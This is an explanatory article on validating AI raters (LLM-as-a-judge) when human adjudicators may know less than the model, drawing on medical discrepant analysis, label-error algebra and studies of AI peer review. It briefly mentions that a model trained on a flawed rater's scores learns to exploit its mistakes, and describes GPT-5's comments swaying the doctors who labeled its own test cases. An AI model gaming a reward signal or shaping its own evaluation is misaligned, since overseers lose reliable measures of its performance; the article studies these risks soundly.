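# Validating AI raters when no human reviewer is better informed than the model

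## What does an expert adjudicator do, and what must be true for it to work?

An AI rater is an AI model that judges the quality or correctness of work such as an essay, a mathematical proof, a news claim or, very often, the output of another AI model. Researchers usually call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge", after the large language models behind chatbots. Developers use AI raters to score new models on benchmarks and to train models, where the rater's score serves as a reward and the model learns to produce whatever scores well. Scientists use them to review papers, and fact-checkers use them to test claims against published sources.

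The main attraction of AI raters is volume. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) put 3,135 prompts about politics and current events to four chatbots and used AI raters to check every verifiable claim in the roughly 12,500 answers. At the reported average number of claims per answer, this comes to about 190,000 claims, more than any panel of journalists could check every month.

A rater's mistakes carry over into whatever people build on its ratings. A benchmark with a bad rater can rank the wrong model first, and a model trained on a bad rater's scores learns to exploit the rater's mistakes. So someone has to validate the rater by finding out how often its ratings are right. There is no settled way to do this. The US standards body NIST wrote in the announcement of its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices for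 valid AI evaluations are only beginning to emerge. Most teams compare the rater's ratings with people's and call in an expert where the comparison gives no clear answer.

### The procedure

In a hypothetical example, a health website wants to know whether an AI rater can replace its human fact-checker. Both mark the same 200 claims as true or false, and neither sees the other's marks. They agree on 160 claims. The website sends the other 40, the disputed cases, to an adjudicator, who is a senior physician. She sides with the AI rater on 24 and with the fact-checker on 16.

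Her verdict on each disputed claim becomes its reference label, the answer that counts as correct. For the 160 undisputed claims, the mark both raters gave becomes the reference label, and nobody reviews those claims again. The website then scores both raters against all 200 labels. The AI rater matches 184 (92%) and the fact-checker 176 (88%), so the website concludes that the AI rater is slightly better.

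Adjudication procedures vary between projects. In NewsBench, at least two domain specialists label each case and a senior practitioner settles their disagreements before Wilde and colleagues score the AI rater against the result. Under the annotation guide in *Thomson* (2026), deadlocks between annotators go to a neutral quality-check expert, so that the person who argues longest does not win by default. For *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two annotators labeled 120 records of AI agents at work without seeing any automated verdict. They disagreed on at least one point in 62 of the records, and each disagreement was settled in an adjudication meeting with a written justification.

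These designs share a premise that Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) state openly in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, their account of the method behind NewsBench. Once the experts have fixed their labeling protocol, engineers adjust the AI rater until it reproduces the expert labels, and they never adjust the labels to fit the rater. This is sensible if the experts are right, but when the rater is right and the experts are wrong, the procedure records an error by the rater.

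Some of the AI rater's apparent mistakes were mistakes in the expert labels. Wilde and colleagues had senior fact-checkers re-examine more than 200 claims that the AI rater had marked false and the experts had marked true. In 60% of them, the AI rater had either flagged a real error or found a meaningful ambiguity. For instance, one answer said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile program had expired when some remained. The 60% includes both real errors and debatable ones, so it is not the experts' error rate.

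### Better informed on the disputed cases

The adjudicator's verdicts improve on the ratings she reviews only if she is better informed than both parties, meaning she is more likely than either to be right on the disputed cases. This is a stricter condition than being more accurate on average, and the invented example shows why.

Suppose someone knew the truth about all 200 claims. On the 40 disputed claims, the AI rater is right 30 times and the fact-checker 10 times. On the 160 undisputed claims, they are both right 148 times and both wrong 12 times. The AI rater is therefore right on 178 of the 200 claims, or 89%. If the physician had marked all 200 herself, she would have got 158 of the undisputed claims and 26 of the disputed ones right, a total of 184, or 92%, so she is the better judge overall. But the procedure shows her only the 40 disputed claims, where she is right 65% of the time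 and the AI rater is right 75% of the time. The website would have had better labels if it had copied the AI rater's answers. Its final scores also put the two raters four points apart, when the real gap is ten.

AI raters seem to perform differently on disputed cases than on the rest. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) studies AI raters that check whether a cited source is relevant and supports the claim attached to it. Six raters labeled the cases, and a human decided the 378 on which they were not unanimous. On those cases, individual models agreed with the human 38% to 85% of the time on relevance and 43% to 67% of the time on factual support. The ranking of the models also differed substantially from that on the full set. Low agreement could reflect the human's mistakes as well as the model's, but either way an average score over all cases is a poor guide to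 who is right on the disputed ones.

The procedure does not test whether the adjudicator meets the requirement. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a human who could not see the benchmark's labels adjudicated 69 disagreements between a rater called JEV and GPT-6 Astra. The human sided with GPT-6 on 57, with JEV on one, and reached no decision on the rest. Those decisions may well be correct, but the count alone is not enough to tell how often the human was right. Using a stronger AI model as the adjudicator raises the same problem. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), GPT-5.5 blindly regraded 40 proofs on which cheaper AI raters and human graders disagreed. It agreed with the human grade slightly more than half the time, which settled little, and someone would still have to show that GPT-5.5 was better informed than the human graders.

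What could make an adjudicator better informed?

- **Knowledge.** Goldfarb and colleagues rest their case for experts on this. They cite the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that expert intuition is valid where the field has learnable regularities and the expert has had long practice with feedback. A stronger model erodes this advantage most directly, because broad knowledge is much of what makes it stronger.
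- **Time.** A physician can spend an hour on a claim that the fact-checker gave two minutes. Against a model that can read a hundred documents in that hour, the extra time is worth much less.
- **Tools.** Search engines and databases once separated the careful checker from the quick one. The AI rater that checks claims in NewsBench already searches the web when it needs to.
- **Hidden facts.** The adjudicator may have seen the patient's record, or know how the case turned out, or know that an experimenter planted a mistake in the text. Greater ability does not by itself give a model access to any of this, so it is the one advantage that can survive.

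*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) describes an adjudication in which the humans had none of these advantages. The cases were summaries of news articles where the published human label and two AI raters did not all agree about whether the summary contained unsupported content. Two of the paper's authors adjudicated, with no experience of the task. They saw the same article and summary as the models, plus the old label and the models' stated reasons. Where both models contradicted the old label, the adjudicators sided with the models in 71% of cases on one dataset and 87% on the other. If the adjudicators still disagreed after discussion, a majority of five labels decided, and two of those five came from the AI raters under test. The models may have been right in most of these cases, but the design cannot show whether their reasons were correct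 or merely persuasive. It therefore cannot show whether the resulting rise in measured accuracy, of up to 8.5 percentage points, is real.

### Doctors and fact-checkers on the same medical text

Two qualified adjudicators can also produce different reference labels when one relies more on knowledge and the other more on tools. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, tested this on 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. They split the answers into sections at line breaks. First-pass annotators (medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers) and GPT-5, the AI rater, marked whether each section contained a factual error. Of the 834 sections sent to adjudication, 95% were there because the annotators disagreed with one another or with GPT-5.

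General practitioners judged all 834 sections from what they already knew and were not required to do research. Fact-checkers judged the same sections but had to find a trusted source and copy out the passage that best supported their verdict. The doctors found errors in about 84% of sections and the fact-checkers in about 75%. The two groups agreed on 73% of sections, but they would have agreed on about 67% if each had flagged sections at random at those rates. Pairs of doctors who saw the same section agreed 81% of the time, which is also close to chance given how often doctors found an error.

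One of the disagreements concerned Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne infection. A chatbot had written that it can cause long-term fatigue and dizziness in teenagers, and a first-pass annotator objected. The doctor judged the answer correct, reasoning that this is a possible complication for some people. The fact-checker searched the pages of major clinics, did not find it among the listed symptoms and complications, and labeled the claim a fabrication. Clinics' pages for patients are not exhaustive, so the omission is weak evidence that the claim is false, but the doctor cited no source that anyone could check.

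Adjudicators can also agree on a label while disagreeing about the facts. Another chatbot answer said that cystic fibrosis patients need 200–300% of the standard calorie intake. Both adjudicators recorded an error in that section, which also contained other mistakes, but they disagreed about the calorie figure. The fact-checker had found a hospital document saying that teenagers with the disease need 30–50% more calories than other teenagers, while the doctor wrote that many children do need two to three times the usual intake.

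The choice of reference labels changed GPT-5's scores a great deal, though its output stayed the same. Precision is the share of GPT-5's error flags that match labeled errors, and recall is the share of labeled errors that GPT-5 flagged.

| Reference labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous first-pass annotators only | 2% | 83% |
| With the doctors' verdicts added | 90% | 71% |
| With the fact-checkers' verdicts added | 90% | 80% |

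Judged against the first set of labels, GPT-5 appears useless because it raises so many false alarms. Judged against the others, it appears far better than the individual first-pass annotators, who caught only about 20% of the errors. The adjudicated scores somewhat overstate its performance, because its own flags helped determine which sections were reviewed again. When Cecil and Freedman ran GPT-5 again, precision fell to about 82% and recall to 67% against the doctors' labels and 74% against the fact-checkers'.

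A more serious difficulty is that the adjudicators read the earlier reviewers' comments before giving a final verdict, and GPT-5 had written nearly half of these comments. The question to doctors who had not yet found an error began "Assuming the comments are correct". In 12% of their judgments, the doctors first answered that they would need to do research, then recorded an error in almost all of these cases after reading the comments. In another 8%, they changed their answer from "no error" to an error. Some of these changes were surely improvements. One doctor initially found no error in a section that listed ulcerative colitis as a cause of greasy stools, then read GPT-5's objection and wrote "I was initially wrong". But Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that a compelling but incorrect comment could sway the adjudicator. GPT-5 therefore influenced the labels used to evaluate it, and the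 study has no outside standard to show whether the doctors, the fact-checkers or GPT-5 were right most often.

### When several ratings are reasonable

Many disputed cases have no correct answer, or none under the instructions the raters received, although the argument so far has assumed that they do. In NewsBench the experts agreed only moderately on whether claims were factual, and Wilde and colleagues trace most of the disagreement to how strictly each expert applied the standard. For example, whether "most states" openly say that the UN Security Council has a legitimacy problem depends on what counts as evidence for "most". Other disputes come from the rating form. In the study of proof grading, 45 of the disputes were over proofs that the AI raters passed and the human graders did not. In 32 of these the human had given a 4 or a 5 out of 7, but the AI raters had to round because they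 could only give 0, 1, 6 or 7, and a 6 counted as a pass.

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call the general problem "rating indeterminacy", meaning that a single rater, human or AI, may find more than one rating of the same item reasonable. This differs from ordinary disagreement, where each rater is sure of one answer and the answers conflict. Rating indeterminacy arises when the item lacks context or when the instructions leave a word like "toxic" partly undefined.

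The usual rating form conceals whether raters find both answers reasonable, because it forces a single choice. Let *a* be the share of raters who find only "toxic" reasonable, *b* the share who find both answers reasonable, and *p* the chance that someone in this second group ticks "toxic" when forced to choose. The share of "toxic" marks is then *a* + *pb*. A result of 50% could mean that half the raters are certain the comment is toxic and half are certain it is not (*a* = 0.5, *b* = 0), or that all of them accept both answers and pick one at random (*a* = 0, *b* = 1, *p* = 0.5). Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the underlying views from forced choices unless the instructions specify how to resolve such cases, for example by choosing "maybe" when both answers seem reasonable. Where that is impossible, they recommend asking raters for a "response set", meaning every rating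 they consider reasonable.

This matters for validation because people and models break ties differently. An AI rater can share the human view of an item completely and still be marked wrong for choosing the other acceptable answer. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that validation against forced choices could select an AI rater that performed as much as 31% worse than the one their method selected. They had no human response sets for these tasks, so they varied an assumption about what the sets would look like. The 31% therefore indicates how bad the error can get, but is little guide to its typical size.

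Under NewsBench's tie-breaking rule, a factual claim is marked false only if evidence clearly contradicts it, and true if it is ambiguous. By that standard, the AI rater's ambiguous flags in the senior review were errors, even if the reasoning behind them was defensible. Goldfarb and colleagues also allow for "reasonable pluralism", meaning deep disagreement among competent experts. They put such cases to a larger group and, if that fails, to a majority vote, though a different panel might have produced a different label.

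When a question has a correct answer, an AI rater surpasses an expert if it is right more often. That definition doesn't apply when several ratings are acceptable, so anyone who claims that a model has surpassed the experts must first say what it does better. It could be better than a single expert at identifying the exact range of ratings that informed people accept, or at applying a written standard consistently. A model could improve on experts in only one of these ways.

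Agreement figures cannot replace the missing definition. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers with 45 scientists, AI raters judged how significant each reviewer's criticism was. They agreed with one another far more (0.83 to 0.88 on a scale that corrects for chance) than two human experts did (0.44), and they seem to share a standard of their own. The study has no direct evidence on whether that standard is closer to the truth than the human one. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), which presents a web dataset, had six people sort documents into categories and found that each person agreed more with two AI models than with the other people. The paper offers this as a reason to use AI models as reference annotators. But a model that had only learned the most typical human answer would produce the same pattern, including on documents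 where that answer is wrong.

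## What happens to the results when the AI rater is more accurate than the adjudicator?

For yes/no questions with a correct answer, simple algebra shows how much an under-informed adjudicator distorts the results. Suppose the AI rater is right on a share *a* of all cases and the human rater on a share *h*. Assume their errors are independent, so a mistake by one does not change the chance of a mistake by the other. Assume also that the adjudicator is right on a share *c* of the disputed cases, regardless of which rater is right.

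A case becomes a dispute when exactly one rater is right. The AI rater alone is right on a share *a*(1 − *h*) of cases, and the human rater alone on *h*(1 − *a*). The AI rater is therefore right in this share of disputes:

*t* = *a*(1 − *h*) / [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)]

Anyone who always sided with the AI rater would label a share *t* of the disputes correctly. The adjudicator improves on that only if *c* is greater than *t*. In the health website's example, *t* was 75% and the physician's *c* was 65%, so the labels were less accurate than if she had always sided with the AI rater.

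### A worked example

Suppose the AI rater is right 95% of the time and the human rater 80%. In 1,000 cases, they are both right on 760 and both wrong on 10. Only the AI rater is right on 190, and only the human rater on 40. That makes 230 disputes (23% of cases), so *t* is 190/230, or 82.6%.

An adjudicator who is right on 80% of disputes settles 184 of the 230 correctly. Together with the 760 cases where both raters were right, that makes 944 correct labels, or 94.4%. Using the AI rater's answers for every case would have given 950.

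The scores are further off than the labels. The AI rater scores 93%, because it gets credit for the 770 cases on which the raters agreed, 152 disputes where the adjudicator rightly sides with it, and 8 where she wrongly does. The human rater scores 84%, from the same 770 cases plus the 70 disputes where she sides with the human. The measured gap is therefore 9 points, while the true gap is 15.

Each dispute that the adjudicator gets wrong moves credit from the rater who earned it to the one who did not, so in general:

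apparent gap = (*a* − *h*)(2*c* − 1)

An adjudicator who is right half the time makes the two raters look equally accurate, and one who is right less often reverses their order. The website cannot detect this from the results. Its adjudicator sided with the AI rater in 160 disputes and with the human rater in 70, but the website would see the same split if she never erred and the real gap were 9 points. An appendix to *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a paper on auditing AI outputs with human help, covers the general case. An analyst can correct for the human's error rates if they are known. If they are unknown, the analyst generally needs more than one human label per output, or further assumptions, to determine the model's accuracy.

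The threshold is easier to understand in odds. With only two possible answers, adjudication amounts to a majority vote among the AI rater, the human rater and the adjudicator. The odds of being right are 19 to 1 for the AI rater, and 4 to 1 for both the human rater and an adjudicator at 80%. When the two humans disagree with the AI rater, their combined odds are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, which is still less than 19 to 1. Adjudication makes the labels less accurate than the AI rater's own only when the AI rater's odds exceed the product of the two humans' odds. An adjudicator who was right on 85% of disputes would be less accurate than this AI rater but would still raise the accuracy of the labels to about 95.6%.

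That margin disappears quickly as the AI rater improves:

| AI rater's accuracy | Threshold *t* if the human rater is 80% accurate | Threshold *t* if the human rater is 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| 95% | 82.6% | 67.9% |
| 99% | 96.1% | 91.7% |

When the AI rater is 99% accurate and the human rater is 80% accurate, an adjudicator who is right on 80% of their disputes leaves about 43 wrong labels in 1,000. The AI rater alone would leave 10.

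### An adjudicator who defers

The adjudicator can also fail in the opposite way, by accepting whatever the AI rater concluded. The AI rater then matches every label and scores 100%, while the human rater scores 77%, which is how often the two raters agreed. An AI rater that answered at random would also score 100%, so the validation doesn't measure accuracy.

Partial deference is harder to spot. Suppose the AI rater is right on 80% of cases and the human rater on 95%. The adjudicator always finds the right answer when she looks, but on 79% of disputes she accepts the AI rater's verdict without looking. She sides with the AI rater in 190 disputes and with the human rater in 40, so the AI rater scores 96% and the human rater 81%. If the raters' accuracies are swapped and the adjudicator checks every dispute, the scores are the same. A high score for the AI rater therefore cannot by itself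 distinguish a good rater from a deferential adjudicator.

Hiding the raters' answers from adjudicators removes the most direct way for them to defer to the AI. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had two experts re-judge cases where AI models contradicted the published label. The experts saw the cases in shuffled order, without either answer. *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a study of social bias in chatbot conversations, showed annotators the AI rater's label and reasons, but only for cases where they had already disagreed with it, and asked whether its label was acceptable. Many said it was. The paper rightly uses the independent first-round labels as its main measure of agreement and treats the second-round answers as a description of the ambiguous cases. Experiments on AI-written critiques give direct evidence of how often people defer.

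### The ceiling on agreement

Errors in the reference labels also limit what any score can mean, however the labels were produced. If 90% of the labels are correct, a perfect rater scores 90%, because it disagrees with every wrong label. An AI rater that is right 95% of the time, with errors independent of those in the labels, scores only 86%.

If 90% of the reference labels are correct, a perfect rater scores 90%, and a rater can score higher only by agreeing with some of the wrong labels. A rater that repeats half of the reference's errors and makes no others is 95% accurate and scores 95%. One that repeats all of them is 90% accurate and scores 100%. At scores this high, choosing the top-scoring rater can mean choosing the one that best reproduces the experts' mistakes. Tuning a rater to expert labels, as NewsBench did, carries the same risk.

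A few projects estimate the ceiling that label errors place on meaningful accuracy scores. *TamilEOT* (2026) presents a dataset for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished talking. It estimates that 97.1% of its test labels are correct, based on a listener's check of 197 clips. A measured accuracy much above that would mean agreeing with labelling errors, but the best model scored only 86%. The listener also got three of the 197 checks wrong, which came to light because all seven of the project's labellers contradicted them.

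Researchers can measure the human's errors on cases with known answers and then correct for them. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) looks for wrong labels in image benchmarks. On control images with known answers, its human annotator never rejected a correct label but accepted 29% of the wrong ones. Such an annotator catches 71% of wrong labels, so if they call half the labels in a sample wrong, the corrected share is 0.50/0.71, or about 70%. The correction fails when a judge can hardly tell right labels from wrong ones. On one benchmark in the same paper, the AI judges flagged only 1 of 14 labels that the human had found wrong, and an estimate of the share of wrong labels based on their flags ranged from 16% to 70%.

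The ceiling can also hide which of two AI raters is better. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, the cheap rater JEV and GPT-6 scored about the same (87.5% and 86.7%) on 240 answers from HaluEval, a benchmark for spotting unsupported statements. Both raters contradicted the benchmark's label on 26 of these answers, and blinded human reviewers sided with the raters on 24 of them. When the human verdicts replaced the labels on the reviewed answers, GPT-6 led by 98.3% to 95.8%. The paper treats the corrected figures as a sensitivity analysis rather than new accuracy scores, because the reviewers saw a selected sample and belonged to the research team. Even so, the reviewers' agreement with the raters on 24 of 26 answers is hard to explain unless many labels were wrong.

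### Shared errors and hard disputes

The adjudicator never sees the 10 cases in 1,000 on which both raters are wrong. Each of these cases gets a wrong reference label, and both raters get credit for matching it. Even if the adjudicator never erred, the measured accuracies in the worked example would be 96% and 81%, each one point too high, although the gap between them would be correct.

One percentage point can matter a great deal when the rater is looking for something rare. If only 50 of the 1,000 claims are false and both raters pass 10 of them, a fifth of the false claims are labeled true, and the website will never find out that its rater misses them.

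Assuming that the raters err independently keeps the number of these cases low, but that assumption is rarely safe. Suppose the raters' accuracies stay at 95% and 80%, but both raters are wrong on 30 cases in 1,000 instead of 10. Disputes fall from 230 to 190, and *t* rises to 89.5%. The adjudicator who is right on 80% of disputes now produces labels that are 93.2% correct, and the AI rater's score rises from 93% to 95%. At the extreme, if the AI rater errs only on cases that the human also gets wrong, it is right in every dispute and no adjudicator can improve on it.

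*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) argues that labelling errors have a structure: some items, annotators and contexts produce more of them than others. AI raters show something similar. The JEV study sorted 4,850 judgments by how many of 13 other AI raters contradicted the benchmark's label. Thirteen raters that were each wrong on a fifth of cases, independently, would be wrong ten or more at a time on about 2 judgments in 100,000. In the study, at least ten contradicted the label on 311 judgments, or 6%. Some of these are surely errors in the labels, as the HaluEval result suggests, so the figure is not a measure of shared AI mistakes. But it does rule out treating several AI raters as independent witnesses against a label. (Nor does it say how often AI raters share errors with people, which is what the threshold depends on.)

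Hard cases are one reason errors cluster, and they hurt the procedure in two ways. Both raters fail more often on them, which raises *t* for raters of a given overall accuracy. Disputes are also harder for the adjudicator than ordinary cases, which lowers *c*. In TamilEOT, an estimated 99.3% of labels were right where the two recorded sources of evidence agreed, and 93.5% where they conflicted, which is roughly nine times the error rate. Anyone who uses the threshold therefore has to measure *c* on disputes.

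The results also depend on whose mistakes the adjudicator tends to repeat. A senior physician who trained from the same textbooks as the fact-checker will tend to confirm the fact-checker's errors, while one who consults a chatbot built on the same model as the AI rater will tend to confirm the AI rater's. In the table, the two raters' true accuracies stay at 95% and 80%, their errors are independent of each other, and only the adjudicator changes.

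| Adjudicator | Labels correct | AI rater's score | Human rater's score | Apparent gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 99.0% | 96.0% | 81.0% | 15.0 |
| Right on 80% of disputes | 94.4% | 93.0% | 84.0% | 9.0 |
| Right on 65%, because disputes are hard | 91.0% | 90.8% | 86.3% | 4.5 |
| Leans towards the human rater (right on 70% of disputes where the AI rater is right, 95% of the rest) | 93.1% | 90.5% | 86.5% | 4.0 |
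| Leans towards the AI rater (right on 95% of disputes where the AI rater is right, 30% of the rest) | 95.3% | 97.9% | 79.2% | 18.7 |
| Always sides with the AI rater | 95.0% | 100.0% | 77.0% | 23.0 |

The same two raters can thus appear 4 points apart or 23.

### Discrepant analysis in medical testing

Medical laboratories faced this problem in the 1990s. New tests that amplify DNA could find chlamydia and other infections that the older method, growing the organism in culture, sometimes missed. Culture was the reference, so a real infection that only the new test found counted as a false positive. To reduce this bias against the new tests, researchers ran a third test on the specimens where the two methods disagreed and corrected the reference accordingly. This procedure, called discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution, is the same as adjudication except that a laboratory test replaces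 the physician.

Alula Hadgu, of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, criticized discrepant analysis in *The Lancet* in 1996, and a long and sometimes bitter argument followed. Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, found that it usually overestimates a test's performance. The size of the error depends on the accuracy of all three tests and on how many specimens are abnormal. When few are, the estimate of sensitivity (the share of real infections that a test detects) is affected most. Defenders replied that the estimates of specificity (the share of uninfected people whom the test correctly clears) had little bias and were typically better than those based on culture alone. Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, disputed this, and Hadgu (2000), in *Discrepant Analysis Is an Inappropriate and Unscientific Method*, rejected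 the method outright.

The US medical regulator, the FDA, took the critics' side in its guidance to test makers. Its worked example has 220 patients, of whom 51 have the condition. The new test and the older one disagree on nine, and a perfect third test sides with the new test on eight of these. The two tests agree on the other 211 patients but are both wrong on seven, including six who have the condition and whom both tests miss. Since the example includes the truth about every patient, it is possible to work out how each way of scoring the new test does:

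| | Truth | Scored against the older test | After resolving the disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 86.3% | 90.9% | 97.8% |
| Specificity | 99.4% | 97.2% | 100.0% |
| Overall accuracy | 96.4% | 95.9% | 99.5% |

The defenders have a point about specificity, because resolving the disagreements brings the estimated specificity closer to the truth. But the estimated sensitivity moves much further away, even though the third test makes no mistakes, because the six missed patients now count as healthy. A test that misses one case in seven appears to miss one in 46.

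The FDA adds that this procedure can never lower the apparent agreement. Resolving a disagreement either leaves it in place or turns it into an agreement, and nobody re-examines the agreements. Settling the disagreements by coin flip would also raise the figure. A recent guide to evidence-based laboratory medicine, *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC*, still gives "discrepant testing" as an example of how to introduce bias.

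AI researchers have since adopted much the same method, mostly without using its name. Nahum and colleagues kept the original label wherever their group of AI models agreed with it, and used the experts' verdict elsewhere. They reported that models may perform up to 15% better than the old labels suggested. Two of their four datasets show why a rise in agreement between models and labels is weak evidence on its own. On BEGIN, a set of chatbot replies, the models disagreed with 34.4% of the labels and the experts overturned 62% of those, which raises agreement from about 66% to 87%. On PAWS, a set of paraphrases, the experts overturned only 28% of the disputed labels, yet agreement still rose from about 78% to 84%. Settling the PAWS disputes by coin toss would have raised it to about 89%. How often the experts sided with the models is more informative. With experts who saw neither answer,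 it suggests that the models were right more often than the old labels on BEGIN and less often on PAWS.

Coin flips are also a useful comparison for the results of Atasoy and colleagues, whose adjudicators saw the models' reasons. After adjudication, the share of summaries on which both models and the label agreed rose by 6.4 points on one dataset. This share could not have fallen, because the researchers kept the label wherever all three already agreed. Both models had contradicted the label on about 9% of the summaries in that dataset, so coin flips would have produced about 4.5 of the 6.4 points.

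According to the FDA, unbiased estimates of sensitivity and specificity require the third test to be a reference standard, meaning the best available method for establishing the truth, and to cover at least a sample of the cases on which the first two tests agree. Outside knowledge can sometimes replace part of this checking. *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation* compared an updated diagnostic model with its predecessor by adjudicating only 307 of 4,302 episodes and supplying further inputs to the calculation. It estimated the new model's specificity at 87.5%, against 88.9% in a separate validation. Analysts who rely on such adjustments need to check the assumptions behind them. In *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2003), an earlier draft, the FDA warns that one common correction assumes independent errors, which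 may not hold when the new test measures the same substance as the old one. The assumption may also fail for an AI rater that learned from human judgments.

Researchers validating an AI rater can easily check a sample of the undisputed cases too. The JEV study checked 20 cases on which both AI raters matched the benchmark's label. The humans confirmed 18 of the labels and could not decide the other two. This is reassuring but imprecise, because finding no errors in 18 decided cases is compatible with an error rate of up to about 15%.

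When the AI rater is more accurate than the adjudicator, the requirement for a reference standard is the one that fails. In the worked example, the raters' shared answer is right in 98.7% of the cases where they agree. If the adjudicator who is right 80% of the time checks 100 of these cases, she will object to about 21, and about one of those objections will be justified. She might do better than 80% on undisputed cases, since they are easier, but her corrections would remove more errors than they added only if she were right on more than 98.7% of them.

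## Have AI raters already overtaken the best human reviewers?

How much this matters in practice depends on whether AI raters are more accurate than the experts who check them. The boldest claim that they are comes from peer review, where researchers point out faults in a colleague's draft and suggest repairs. A peer reviewer is a rater who gives reasons, so the same problems of validation apply. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared reviews by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 with reviews by well-paid experts and found the AI reviews better on every measure they tried.

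### Paid experts against Claude Opus 4.8

The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives academics comments on their drafts before they submit them to a journal. Specialists choose a reviewer from another institution, and rapidPeer pays that person well to read the whole paper and write at least a page and a half of constructive suggestions. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality. King and Worthington used every eligible submission from 2019 to 2026, a total of 124 manuscripts with 134 human reviews. King directs the institute that developed rapidPeer and, according to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*, had expected the study to justify human reviewing, but the result went against the service.

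Claude reviewed every manuscript under two conditions. In one, it received the human reviewers' guidelines word for word and had no tools. In the other, it had a custom prompt and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared the AI and human reviews, overall and on up to seven aspects such as methods and framing. GPT-5.5 saw every pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*). The AI review won overall in every pair.

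Three former editors of leading journals also compared ten randomly chosen pairs of reviews, without knowing that one review in each pair came from an AI model. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that they chose the AI review in 26 of their 30 judgments. The advantage persisted among reviews of similar length and after King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. The AI reviews cited no fabricated sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human reviewers' rate.

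Earlier comparisons were less one-sided. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, where human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. They also cite a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, where two editors rated reviews by three AI models above the human ones on five of seven criteria.

### Who was qualified to judge the reviews?

Judging which of two reviews is better requires knowing whether their criticisms are correct and important. GPT-5.5 made its overall ranking from the two reviews alone, so it could not distinguish a sharp criticism from a plausible misreading of the paper. King and Worthington repeated the comparison with the manuscript supplied, and GPT-5.5 still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs, so the missing manuscript does not explain its preference. Using a judge from another company stops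 a model from grading its own work, but it does not make the two models' errors independent. Claude and GPT-5.5 may share mistaken beliefs about a field, and then GPT-5.5 would give Claude credit for stating them.

The editors are a useful check because their errors are less likely to match Claude's. However, the manuscripts came from a collection that ranges from formal mathematical models to purely qualitative work, and few editors specialize in all of that. rapidPeer chose each reviewer for knowledge of the paper's subject, so on a technical point an editor may well have known less than the human reviewer whose review they were judging. The sample was also small, with only ten manuscripts. If the 30 judgments were independent, the editors' true rate of preferring AI reviews could be anywhere from about 70% to 95%, and the real uncertainty is larger because all three editors judged the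 same ten pairs. The result is good evidence that experienced editors prefer these AI reviews, but much weaker evidence about how large the difference in quality is.

The error rate is more informative than the preferences, because a well-written claim can still be false. King and Worthington checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. This catches a reviewer who complains that a paper omits its sample size when the number is on page four, but it is less suited to catching one who is wrong about good practice in the field. A model that can process an entire manuscript at once should be especially good at avoiding the first kind of error.

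King and Worthington compared how good the advice looked but did not measure whether the papers improved after revision, even though rapidPeer reviews are meant to help authors revise. Turner points out that the results also do not address peer review's other job, helping editors decide what to publish. The political scientist Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, accepts that the AI reviews won on basically every metric but thinks that the paper overclaims and does not substantiate its headline. Musgrave also asked a newer Claude model to review the paper, and it made further criticisms, though counting these as support for Musgrave assumes that AI reviews have some value.

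Writing a better review is also different from being more accurate than an adjudicator. A reviewer has to find the problems and can miss one entirely, while an adjudicator only has to decide whether a specific claim, such as "the control group is contaminated", is true. An expert who would never have noticed the problem might still judge the claim correctly. So even if Claude writes better reviews than every rapidPeer reviewer, those reviewers might still be able to settle disputes about what Claude wrote.

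### Scientists judging one criticism at a time

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* comes closer to measuring accuracy. In that study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and the rest from three AI models, which could read the supplementary files and code and search the web. For each criticism, a scientist in a matching subfield judged first whether it was correct, then how significant it was, and then whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. The scientist also named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

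| Reviewer | Criticisms correct | Significance (0–2) | Correct, significant and well evidenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 36.2% |

The AI models were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but the problems they correctly identified tended to be more important. Most of their mistakes came from a limited grasp of a subfield's conventions, losing track of material across long papers and supplements, and inflating minor issues. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they thought GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human on 48.6% of papers.

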